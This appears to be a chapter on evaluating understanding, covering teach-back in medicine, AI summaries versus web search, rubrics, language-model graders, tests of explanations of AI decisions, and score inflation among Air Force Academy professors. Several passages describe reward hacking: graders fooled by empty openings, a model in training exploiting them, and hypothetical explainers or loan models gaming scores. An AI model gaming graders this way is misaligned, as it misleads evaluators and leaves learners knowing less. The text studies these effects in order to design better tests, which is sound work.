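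The rule assumes that researchers assign learners individually. If they assign whole classes, they need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many learners, because classmates share a teacher and tend to have similar scores. Here m is the number of learners per class, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes.

The Maryland trial had about 79 students per instructor. If differences between instructors accounted for a tenth of the variation in grades, the factor would be 1 + 78 × 0.1 = 8.8, and the 2,379 students would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.34 standard deviations, nearly five times Khanmigo's effect. Adjusting for students' earlier grades would help, but adding more students to the same 30 classes would hardly help, so the researchers would need more instructors.

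## Teach-back: from the clinic to advice written after using a chatbot

Solving a new problem shows that a learner can use an idea, but it may not show how the learner thinks the idea works. In teach-back, learners explain the idea in their own words. Doctors and nurses use teach-back to check that patients have understood them, and researchers have used a similar task to compare chatbots with web search.

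### Asking patients to say it back

Clinicians often ask patients whether they understand, and patients often say yes. In The Hospitalist's *Teach Back Communication Strategy Helps Healthcare Providers Help Their Patients*, the hospital doctor Jeffrey Greenwald says that most yes/no questions "have little relation to assessing a patient's understanding". Clinicians' own impressions are also unreliable. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed that their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly.

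Teach-back replaces the yes/no question with a loop:

1. The clinician explains something, such as how to take a new medicine.
2. The clinician asks the patient to explain it back.
3. If anything is missing or wrong, the clinician explains it again in different words.
4. The clinician asks again, and repeats the loop until the patient gets it right.

For practical skills, such as measuring a dose with a syringe, the patient demonstrates instead. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends that the clinician first say that the aim is to communicate well, so that patients feel less stigma. According to Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, the method is meant to evaluate how clearly the clinician explained, not the listener's memory.

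The idea goes back to the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who developed conversation theory, a theory of learning, in the 1970s. In some of his experiments, students learned how to classify invented Martian animals and then had to teach the classification back. To show that they understood an idea, learners had to both define it and explain how they could work it out from other things they knew. Clinical teach-back usually drops the second requirement, which makes it quicker but easier to pass by repeating words.

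In an early clinical study, *Closing the loop*, Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded visits between 38 doctors and 74 patients who had diabetes and difficulty understanding health information. The doctors checked patients' recall or understanding of only 15 of the 124 new concepts (12%). Patients whose doctors checked had about nine times the odds, compared with other patients, of having better blood sugar control than the group's average.

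This last result is weak evidence that checking helps. Doctors checked in only 12 visits, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 75. The researchers also did not assign doctors to check or not, so the doctors who checked may communicate better in general, or have patients who were already doing well. The blood sugar measure reflects roughly the previous three months, and a single question is unlikely to have changed it that much.

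### What later studies found

Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and judged teach-back effective in 19 of them. But only nine were randomized trials, and the reviewers rated seven of the 20 as weak. The outcomes ranged from recall to hospital readmissions and happiness, so those 19 studies did not necessarily all find better understanding.

Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, measured understanding more directly, in a Dutch emergency department. A researcher asked patients about their diagnosis, treatment and follow-up appointments, and about the symptoms for which they should return to a doctor. The researcher scored each answer from 1 (no comprehension) to 4 (complete comprehension), and repeated the questions by telephone two to four days later.

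| Patients with incomplete comprehension | Usual discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Of at least one topic, at discharge | 49% | 12% |
| Of at least one topic, 2–4 days later | 53% | 34% |
| Of the warning symptoms, at discharge | 41% | 8% |
| Of the warning symptoms, 2–4 days later | 51% | 30% |

Teach-back took an extra 99 seconds on average. The department treated one group of patients as usual and then introduced teach-back for the next group, so the study was not randomized. Nurses had also just taken the teach-back group through the same four topics that the researcher then asked about, so part of that group's advantage at discharge was probably rehearsal. The gap between the groups fell from 37 percentage points to 19 within days.

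Other studies differ on how long the benefit lasts. In one that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, people with diabetes who did teach-back recalled more than those who received only the lesson when tested immediately, but not when tested two weeks later. In another, a teach-back group still knew more after six weeks.

The effect of teach-back is also hard to separate from the effects of whatever clinicians combine it with. Şenol and colleagues reviewed nine randomized trials with parents and other caregivers and found the most consistent benefits in giving children the right dose of medicine, but caregivers in those trials also received aids such as pictograms or a standard syringe. One trial isolated teach-back by adding it to a visual lesson on how much toothpaste to use, and found no reliable difference.

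Şenol and colleagues also describe a 2026 meta-analysis that found no consistent effect of teach-back on knowledge but some improvement in self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can manage a task. The evidence was low quality, but it raises the possibility that teach-back sometimes increases confidence more reliably than understanding. By contrast, *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* lists knowledge among the most consistent improvements.

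### A check that also teaches

Explaining something can improve a person's understanding of it, even if nobody corrects them. In 1994 the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade pupils to read a passage about blood circulation and explain each sentence to themselves as they went. Ten other pupils read the passage twice. The pupils who explained improved more from pre-test to post-test, and those who produced the most explanations all ended with a correct picture of how blood circulates. The groups were small, but a 2018 meta-analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations from prompting learners to explain.

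Clinicians repeat teach-back until the patient succeeds, which is good for patients but complicates measurement. A patient's first attempt mostly reflects the original explanation, but later attempts also reflect the clinician's corrections. Since the last attempt is always a success, it is almost useless for judging the original explanation. In one study of hospital patients with lung disease, 86% used an inhaler correctly after one round of teach-back and everyone did after a second. Recording only the final result would hide the 14% who needed the second round.

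Researchers who want to score an explainer should therefore record the first attempt, before giving any feedback. If they also plan a multiple-choice test, they should ask either all participants or none to teach back. Otherwise one group could do better on the test because its members practised explaining, even if its explainer was no better.

### Advice to a friend

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, used a written task much like the first attempt in teach-back. In seven experiments with 10,462 people in total, they compared learning from AI summaries with learning from ordinary web links. In most of the experiments, they randomly assigned participants to use one or the other to research a practical topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then asked them to write advice for a friend.

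Melumad and Yun had no single score for depth of knowledge. They inferred it from several kinds of evidence, which mostly pointed the same way:

| Evidence | Result for people who learned from AI summaries |
|---|---|
| Participants' own reports | They felt they had learned fewer new things, thought less about their advice and felt less ownership of it |
| Time | They spent less time learning and less time writing |
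| Analysis of the text | Their advice was shorter, mentioned fewer facts and was more like other people's |
| Readers' ratings | Readers found the advice less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to follow it |

The readers did not know which tool the writers had used, so their ratings are more convincing than the writers' own, though a reader who knows little about gardening can't tell whether the advice is right. The text measures have weaknesses too. Padding makes advice longer, and an unusual mistake makes it count as more original. Telling a friend to plant vegetables in a sunny spot is good advice even if everyone gives it.

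Because web links may simply have contained more information, Melumad and Yun gave everyone the same facts in an experiment with 1,979 people. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* that participants typed one query and then saw a prepared set of facts instead of real results. The facts were either spread over linked websites or combined in a summary like ChatGPT's. People who read the summary still showed signs of shallower knowledge. The same pattern appeared in another experiment, which compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overview, a summary that appears above the links.

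Adding links to the summaries did not solve the problem. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes an experiment with about 800 people, some of whom used a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four of those users clicked on any link.

These experiments provide good evidence that people write poorer advice after reading an AI summary, but weaker evidence about how much less they understand, because written advice also depends on effort. Suppose two people each know ten useful things about growing vegetables. If one writes down eight and the other, who is bored, writes down four, their advice will differ in depth even though they know the same amount. Participants who used AI spent less time writing. Yun describes the pattern to NMSU (2025), New Mexico State University's news service, as "Less effort in, sparser and less original thinking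 out." Hedrih also points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by paying a bonus for each correct and relevant idea, or by asking everyone the same questions after they have written their advice. If the gap disappeared, effort would explain most of it. Asking people how hard they worked is not enough. In a study described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, students who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than a control group but did worse on the test.

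A friend who receives thin advice is no better off if the writer understood more than they wrote. But developers who want to fix the explainer need to know whether people failed to understand or just didn't write much, because clearer explanations will not help those who understood but couldn't be bothered to write.

### Grading an explanation

The readers' ratings measured whether advice seemed useful. To measure whether an explanation is right, graders need a rubric, a list of what earns or loses marks. *Information-seeking process and clinical scenario solving* discusses a related way to score what people learn from searching. Learners draw a concept map, a diagram of ideas with lines between them, before and after they search. Some researchers count the ideas, links and levels in each map. This gives a wrong link as much credit as a right one, so a rubric should also deduct marks for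 errors.

Suppose learners have read the refrigerator explanation and must tell a friend how a refrigerator keeps food cold and why its back is warm. One writes fluently:

> A refrigerator keeps food fresh by circulating refrigerant through an evaporator, compressor, condenser and expansion valve. This cycle produces cold, and the warmth at the back is a by-product.

Another is clumsier:

> There's stuff in the pipes and it turns to gas inside the fridge, which sucks heat out of the food. Then a pump thing squashes it so it's hotter than the kitchen, and the heat comes off round the back and it goes runny again. So the warm is the food's heat, plus the electric the pump used.

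A rubric might give one mark for each step and two for each link that explains why something happens. To earn the mark for a step, the learner has to say what happens, not just name the part.

| | Marks | Fluent answer | Clumsy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fluid evaporates inside the cabinet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The compressor squeezes the vapour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The vapour condenses at the back | 1 | 0 | 1 |
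| The fluid returns through a narrow valve | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaporation takes in heat, so the inside cools | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Squeezing makes the vapour hotter than the room, so heat flows out | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The heat at the back is the heat from inside plus the energy from the plug | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Error: the refrigerator makes cold | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **−2** | **9** |

A grader who gave one mark for naming each of the four main parts would reverse the result, scoring the fluent answer four and the clumsy answer zero.

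The weights are a matter of judgement, so researchers should fix them before reading any answers. They should also base the rubric on the subject, not the explainer's text. If they copy the text's main points, learners have to repeat any errors in those points to get full marks, and they lose marks for expressing the physics differently.

Two people should grade a sample of answers independently, without knowing which explainer each learner had. A high rate of agreement can still be misleading if most answers get the same mark. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

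kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two graders decide whether each of 100 answers contains a certain idea. Each says yes to 80, and they agree on 84. Two graders who said yes to 80% at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.50, only half of the possible improvement over chance. The graders should discuss the answers they disagreed on and clarify the rubric.

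### Language models as graders

Grading thousands of free answers by hand is expensive, so researchers would like language models to do it. In 2023 the physicist Gerd Kortemeyer tested GPT-4 on two standard collections of students' short science answers. Without special training, it did about as well as older grading systems that experts built by hand, but worse than language models trained specifically for grading. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer models may do considerably better.

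A grader's agreement on ordinary students' answers doesn't show how it handles answers written to fool it. When Anna Filighera and colleagues inserted adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers, leaving them still wrong, the accuracy of two grading models based on the older language models BERT and T5 fell by 10 to 22 percentage points. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that newer models sometimes marked an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", even though they had the right answer for comparison. Training a grader on such empty answers largely fixed this weakness.

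A grader's random mistakes mostly make a difference between two explainers harder to detect. Mistakes that favour one explainer's style are worse, because they can make that explainer look better when it isn't. Suppose one group of learners reads about refrigerators in a textbook, another group learns about them from a chatbot, and half of each group understands them afterwards. The grader passes everyone who understands, but also wrongly passes some who don't. That happens to 10% of those who don't understand in the textbook group, and to 40% in the chatbot group, where learners have picked up the chatbot's polished phrases. The pass rates are then 55% and 70%, so the chatbot seems to be 15 points better although it taught no more.

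Researchers can look for this bias by having people grade a random sample from each group and comparing the model's mistakes between groups. They can also add test answers, such as a list of technical terms, a fluent answer with one reversed step, and a correct answer in clumsy language. The grader should be a different model from the explainer, because a model may favour its own wording.

### When the explainer supplies the script

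Expecting a teach-back can improve the original explanation, because clinicians who know that patients will explain it back to them have a reason to use simpler words. Darren DeWalt, a doctor who co-wrote a US government toolkit on the method, told American Medical News (2012) that it "changes how we communicate the information that first time around".

The same pressure can lead an explainer to give learners a script to repeat. A chatbot rewarded for teach-back scores might end its explanation with "In short: a refrigerator doesn't make cold. Evaporation takes heat from the food, squeezing makes the vapour hotter than the room, and the back releases that heat plus the energy from the plug." A learner who repeats this a minute later gets at least six marks out of ten, all for links. Graders could use the rubric to detect the empty answer, but not this one, because everything in it is correct.

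A script can be useful. A patient who can repeat "one tablet three times a day, with food" has what they need, and a good summary helps many learners. But a tester is wrong to treat a repeated summary as evidence that the learner could work anything out from it.

If a language model does the grading, even a poor script can score well. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness described above when a model in training began to produce little more than opening phrases, because its grader rewarded them. An explainer could similarly find phrases that a grader rewards and pass them on to learners.

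An explainer can also raise scores by leaving topics out. In the Dutch study, the researcher skipped any topic that the doctor had not discussed, and doctors had told only 63% of patients which symptoms meant they should come back. This fairly measured how well patients understood what they had heard, but it would be dangerous to base rewards on it, because a doctor could avoid a low score on the hardest topic by never mentioning it. A fixed rubric removes this incentive.

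Waiting before the teach-back makes it harder for learners to repeat what they were told. *Ensuring fidelity*, which describes a diabetes programme for Hispanic and Latino patients, reports that some patients could teach the material back immediately but did not remember it at later visits. However, a delay doesn't specifically distinguish recitation from understanding, because learners may remember a catchy summary longer than a detailed understanding, and those who have gone home can look up the answer.

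A changed case better separates understanding from memorisation. The tester might describe a machine with its evaporating pipes in the garden and its condensing pipes in the living room, and ask what it does to the room and why. The correct answer is that it warms the room, even in winter, by taking heat from the air outside. A learner who understands the refrigerator can work this out by following the heat, but one who has memorised a script that doesn't cover this case may say that the machine cools the room because that is what such machines do.

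Testers can restore what Pask asked for by asking follow-up questions. After a learner says that the compressor squeezes the vapour, the tester can ask why the refrigerator needs that step. The answer is that heat flows by itself only from hotter things to colder ones, so the vapour must become hotter than the kitchen to release heat there. A language model could ask such questions of thousands of people, but the questions must not give away the answer, as "Does it have to be hotter than the room?" would. Every group should also get the same number of questions, because each question is another chance to earn marks.

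It is safer to ignore the learner's wording than to deduct marks for copying the explainer's. Deductions would mainly teach explainers to offer several versions of the script, and would penalize learners who use a technical term correctly. It is also safer to give more marks for the changed case and the follow-up answers than for the first explanation. Testers should choose the changed case and the follow-up questions after the explainer's training has finished, because otherwise it could be trained to prepare learners for them too.

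## Predicting what an AI will do: tests of explanations of its decisions

Researchers can use a bank's AI system as the answer key when testing explanations of its loan decisions, which no textbook covers. They show people explanations of some of the decisions, ask them to predict the system's decisions on other applications, and run the system to check their predictions.

This test has two common forms. In forward simulation, people see a new case and predict the system's decision. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case and the system's decision, then predict what the system would decide if certain details changed. Researchers call a system "simulatable" if people can make such predictions.

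### A loan model with one rule

Suppose a bank's system approves a loan only if the applicant's income is at least three times their total debt, including the new loan. Ana earns £30,000, owes £4,000 and asks for £8,000. She would owe £12,000 and need an income of £36,000, so the system rejects her. The bank explains that it would have approved a loan of £6,000. Researchers could then ask people who read this explanation three questions:

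| Question | Right answer | What the explanation offers |
|---|---|---|
| Would Ana get £6,000? | Yes | The answer itself |
| Would Ana get £8,000 if she first paid off £2,000 of her debts? | Yes, because she would owe £10,000 in total | A hint, if readers guess that old debts count as much as new ones |
| Ben earns £60,000 and owes £15,000. Would he get £6,000? | No, because he would owe £21,000 and need £63,000 | A temptation to say yes, since Ben earns twice as much as Ana |

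The first question tests only recall. The second tests near transfer, and the third tests farther transfer because it concerns another person. Someone who had read the rule could answer all three. Ana may still prefer the bank's explanation, because she learns from it what to do next.

Guessing can also produce a good score. If the system rejects 80% of applicants, someone who always predicts rejection will be right 80% of the time. Testers therefore need a balanced set of cases, or a comparison with people who saw no explanation.

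### Five kinds of explanation

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested explanations of two kinds of small neural network. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions of the networks' outputs.

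In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. The network was wrong on half of the cases in this test, so students could not do well just by working out the true answer. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited version of each case, before and after seeing an explanation of the original.

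| Explanation | What students saw | Change in accuracy, film reviews | Change in accuracy, income |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The features that mattered most in this case, with weights | +1.0 points | +11.3 points |
| Anchor | A rule that nearly always leads to the same output | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | A similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | Small edits that eventually flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 |
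| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

The margins of error were 9 to 13 points, so only LIME's effect on the income task was clearly above zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. Only these two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one such result. No group studied the examples twice without explanations, so practice could also explain some of the improvement.

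One failure shows why an explanation of a single case may not transfer. The network had rated a review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave that word as the condition for the rating. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied and didn't help students predict that the output would become negative.

Students also rated whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the highest rated on both tasks, but hardly changed students' accuracy on the income task. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students were more often right when they rated an explanation highly, although their data could not rule out a modest relationship.

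### Predicting the AI or deciding with its help

Most people who use an AI system want to make a good decision, and predicting the system is at best a step towards that. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI with using it to make decisions, based on 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and got six wrong. It explained half of its answers with photographs of similar meals and half with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

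In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations and explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| People who trusted this version more after predicting | 58% | 42% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
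| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| People who trusted this version more after deciding | 35% | 65% |

The prediction scores did not indicate that photographs of similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes. Trust was an even worse guide, because people making decisions put more trust in the explanations that left them more likely to repeat those mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can simply accept the AI's recommendation.

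However, people in this prediction task saw an explanation of the same plate whose answer they had to predict, so the task did not test transfer. Hase and Bansal had deliberately avoided this overlap in their forward test. The result is therefore weaker evidence against tests that use new cases.

People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 75% of the time. The explanations made people better at using the AI, but people with the AI's help did no better than the AI alone.

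### Confidence before and after a prediction test

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who read explanations of a loan model overestimated how well they understood it. Rozenblit and Keil had found this overconfidence, called the illusion of explanatory depth, with zippers and can openers. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the estimate from an average of 32%. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 percentage points.

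Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 took part online by themselves. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Average self-rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
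| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked people to place a borrower's estimated risk in one of five ranges, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. The supervised group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The online participants were more confident in their answers, though they spent less than half as long exploring the explanations.

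Writing an explanation was enough to lower the supervised group's self-ratings. The online group's ratings fell substantially only when they saw their results, and ended lower than before any explanation. Asking people to explain the model may therefore do little to correct overconfidence if they put little effort into the explanation. The study can't show how much anyone learned from the shading, because no group took the test without it.

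### Questions the explanation can't answer

Some prediction questions can't be answered from the explanation, and a learner who understands the explanation should notice this. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the UK on explanations of simple models that estimated the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

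One explanation was a bar chart showing how much each health measurement mattered to the model overall. The chart showed whether glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise or lower the predicted risk. Of the statements that could be judged from the explanation they were given, people judged 68% correctly with the bar chart and 85% with a map of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements. They judged only 53% correctly with a counterfactual explanation, which gave the smallest change that would alter the result.

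Participants did much worse on statements that the explanations didn't give enough information to judge. The best score was 39%, with the counterfactual explanation, compared with 33% for random guessing. Scores with the two clearer explanations, the chart and the map, were reliably lower than 39%. People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart were also more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell. Some of those who drew the unsupported conclusion may have relied on general knowledge instead of misreading the chart, since a higher body mass index does raise the risk of diabetes.

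*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), a follow-up on credit decisions, tried to correct such mistakes. Initial interviews with nine people showed that presenting several explanations side by side did not reliably help. Some people used a second explanation to confirm what they had wrongly read into the first.

They then built a chatbot modelled on refutation texts, which work like the Sydney refutation video. When someone asked a question that the explanation on screen couldn't answer, the chatbot said so and gave the reason. A fuller version also showed a different explanation that did answer the question. After practising on two applicants, 316 people answered questions about two new applicants without the chatbot:

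| | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limits | Chatbot also answers the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of each factor: unanswerable questions recognised | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves for changing one factor: unanswerable questions recognised | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Contributions of each factor: answerable questions right | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Scores on the answerable questions also rose. They would have fallen if people had improved on the unanswerable questions just by choosing "cannot tell" more often. But the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, so extra time with the explanations may have helped too.

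### Carrying understanding to a second system

People increasingly use several related AI systems and may assume that what they learned about one applies to the next. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) tested a way to help them adjust. In the first experiment, 400 people learned how an AI estimated either disease risk or air pollution. In the disease version, some learned about diabetes before heart disease, and others did the reverse.

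The explanations gave each factor a weight. For the second disease, one group saw how to convert the weights they already knew:

new weight = scale × old weight

When people moved from diabetes to heart disease, the scale for age was 1.6, so if ten extra years added 2 points to the diabetes estimate, they would add 3.2 to the heart disease estimate. Body mass index kept about the same weight, while average blood sugar had a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. Other groups saw no explanation for heart disease, the diabetes weights again, or the heart disease weights with no comparison.

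The group that saw the conversions did best at estimating results for the second system and judging which factors had become more or less important. In the disease version, people did not reliably rate the conversions as more helpful than the other explanations. In earlier interviews, some students had found the conversions complicated.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing people's estimates with the sum of the weighted factors, but the AI was a neural network that this sum only approximated. A person could therefore score perfectly by learning the explanation, even where it gave a different answer from the AI.

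### Hoffman's six measures

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) collected methods for evaluating explanations of AI systems. They drew on earlier research and their own psychometric tests, which are the statistical checks that psychologists use on questionnaires. Most of the methods have close relatives in education or psychology:

| What to measure | Question | Closest relative |
|---|---|---|
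| Goodness | Does the explanation meet sensible criteria before any user sees it? | Expert review of teaching materials |
| Satisfaction | Do users feel that it meets their needs? | Course ratings |
| Mental model | How do users think the system works? | Teach-back and prediction questions, from education and cognitive psychology |
| Curiosity | Do users want an explanation, and of what? | Psychological research on motivation |
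| Trust and reliance | Do users rely on the system when they should, and only then? | Calibration, and psychological research on automation |
| Joint performance | How well do the person and the AI do the job together? | Workplace studies of people and machines |

Only the mental-model measures directly test what a person has understood. Joint performance matters more to an employer, but it can improve without any understanding if people learn to accept the recommendations of an accurate system. In the meal experiment, participants reported more satisfaction and trust with one explanation but performed better with the other when the AI was wrong. Averaging the measures would have hidden this difference, which was the most useful result.

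### Right predictions from a wrong account

An explanation can help people predict a system's decisions even if it misdescribes how the system works. Suppose a bank's system decides by postcode alone, and the postcodes it accepts mostly contain people who earn over £30,000. The bank tells applicants that the system accepts people who earn over £30,000 and rejects everyone else. That rule gives the same decision as the system for 95% of applicants, so people who believe it will usually predict correctly. But if a rejected applicant takes a job that pays over £30,000 and reapplies from the same address, the system will reject them again.

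Counterfactual questions that change the income but keep the postcode can expose this error. Testers can also choose more of the 50 applicants from those whose income and postcode point to different decisions. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, similarly tests predictions on inputs that differ from those explained, because a predictor can do well on familiar inputs by filling in the gaps between known answers.

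*ALMANACS* also describes a problem with testing explanations of systems that are usually right. A physics textbook would help someone predict a good chatbot's answers about refrigerators, even though it contains nothing about how the chatbot produces them. Hase and Bansal's balanced cases guarded against this, because knowing the true answers gave students no advantage in the forward test.

No prediction test can distinguish two processes that always give the same output. A system might compare each applicant with thousands of past borrowers and happen to make the same decisions as the three-times-debt rule from Ana's case. The rule would then predict every decision correctly but misdescribe how the system makes them. The difference might appear only when the bank added new borrowers to its records and the decisions changed.

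Asking a chatbot to explain another system's decision makes a false account more likely. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compared language models' explanations of credit-risk models with factor rankings calculated from those models. The two generally matched poorly unless the language model received the rankings first. The paper therefore recommends using language models to put calculated rankings into words rather than to replace them.

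If the AI that makes the decisions is also rewarded for people's prediction scores, it could raise the scores by rejecting everyone who asks for more than £5,000. That rule is easy to explain and predict, but it is a bad way to lend. Developers should therefore keep the decisions fixed when they compare explanations.

### Is prediction enough?

For many users, being able to predict an AI's decisions may be enough. Ana wants to know whether a smaller loan or a paid-off debt would change the result, and an explanation that lets her predict this correctly gives her what she needs. Chromik and colleagues adopt a similar definition of understanding: a person understands a model if they can see which attributes cause its actions and predict how changes would alter its decisions. People also use cars and medicines successfully with little idea of how they work.

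The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues instead that, for high-stakes decisions, lenders should use models simple enough to read directly, because explanations added to an opaque model only approximate it and can mislead. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the lenders' reply that complex models predict defaults better, which reduces losses, and that regulators accept added explanations once they have been validated.

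The strongest evidence for Rudin's side concerns hidden bias. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed the bias. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) similarly warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can lead users to misunderstand a system and trust it too much.

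How much a prediction test can establish therefore depends on what people will do with the explanation. A counterfactual test on realistic changes gives good evidence of whether an explanation will help an applicant choose what to change. A regulator looking for discrimination needs to know whether the system uses postcode at all, which people's prediction scores can't show. The regulator would have to examine the system directly, for example by changing only the postcode on thousands of applications and counting how many decisions change.

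## Teachers judged by test scores: the US Air Force Academy and score inflation

Schools and universities judged teachers by their students' scores long before anyone trained an AI on such scores. Their records show how teachers behave when they know which test their students will take. Some of the best evidence comes from the US Air Force Academy, where the economists Scott Carrell and James West followed students from one course into the next.

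### One exam and nine later courses

Students' results are usually an unfair way to compare professors, because strong students may choose certain professors, and some professors mark generously. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, explain how the Academy avoids both problems. Its registrar assigns students at random to classes of about 20, after spreading women and recruited athletes evenly. Everyone who teaches a course uses the same syllabus and sets the same exam. The calculus professors mark their exam together, with one marking question 1 for every student, another marking question 2, and so on. They also all see the exam before the students sit it, so they can teach to it.

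Students can't avoid the later courses either. Nine other compulsory courses, from Calculus II to aeronautics, require introductory calculus, and the registrar assigns their professors at random too. Carrell and West used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007 to estimate two effects for each calculus professor:

- **The effect on calculus scores** is how much better or worse the professor's students did in calculus than their entrance scores and backgrounds would predict.
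- **The effect on later scores** is how much better or worse the same students did in the nine later courses. Carrell and West call this "deep learning".

Any one class can do well by luck. Professors taught nearly seven classes each on average, so the model could separate what stayed the same across a professor's classes from what was specific to one class.

Both effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus scores raised them by 0.05 standard deviations, or roughly half a mark out of 100. Professors' effects on later scores varied by about the same amount. To find out whether the same professors did well on both, Carrell and West split the later effect into two parts:

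effect on later scores = ρ × effect on calculus scores + anything else the professor taught

Here ρ is the share of the calculus gain that lasts, so 1 would mean all of it and 0 none. To estimate ρ, Carrell and West took the covariance of professors' effects on calculus scores and on later scores, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, and divided it by the variance of the calculus effect. They got −0.0004/0.0028, or −0.14. Taken literally, this means that professors who raised calculus scores lowered later scores slightly.

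This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the covariance is −0.0051 to 0.0043, which is compatible with both serious harm and gains that last in full. The 2008 working paper, also called *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used three other methods for calculus and got −0.18, −0.60 and −0.31. Its estimates were between 0.01 and 0.08 for science courses with a direct sequel, and between −0.05 and 0.05 for humanities courses. None of these figures suggests that much of an exam gain lasted, but only the calculus figures suggest harm.

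### What the students' ratings rewarded

The conflict looks much sharper in the rankings of calculus professors that Carrell and West calculated:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Effect on calculus scores and effect on later scores | −0.68 |
| Effect on calculus scores and students' ratings | 0.36 |
| Effect on later scores and students' ratings | −0.31 |

Students rated professors on six questions, including how much they had learned. On all six, ratings were higher for professors who raised calculus scores and lower for those who raised scores in later courses. Of about 90 professors, the one whose students did worst in the later courses ranked sixth on ratings and seventh on calculus scores.

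The correlation of −0.68 probably exaggerates the conflict. In the model, a class that was unusually strong in calculus for reasons unrelated to its professor was about as strong in later courses. The model can therefore attribute good results in both to strong classes, but it has to attribute good results in one and bad results in the other to the professor. This pushes each professor's two estimates in opposite directions, even if the true effects are unrelated. Anything linked to one estimate, such as high ratings, will then tend to show the opposite link to the other.

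*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) supports the result for ratings with separate data from Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random. The study measured teachers' effectiveness by their students' grades in later courses, and found that more effective teachers got worse ratings. As in the Harvard physics classes, students' sense of how well they were taught was a poor guide to what they had learned.

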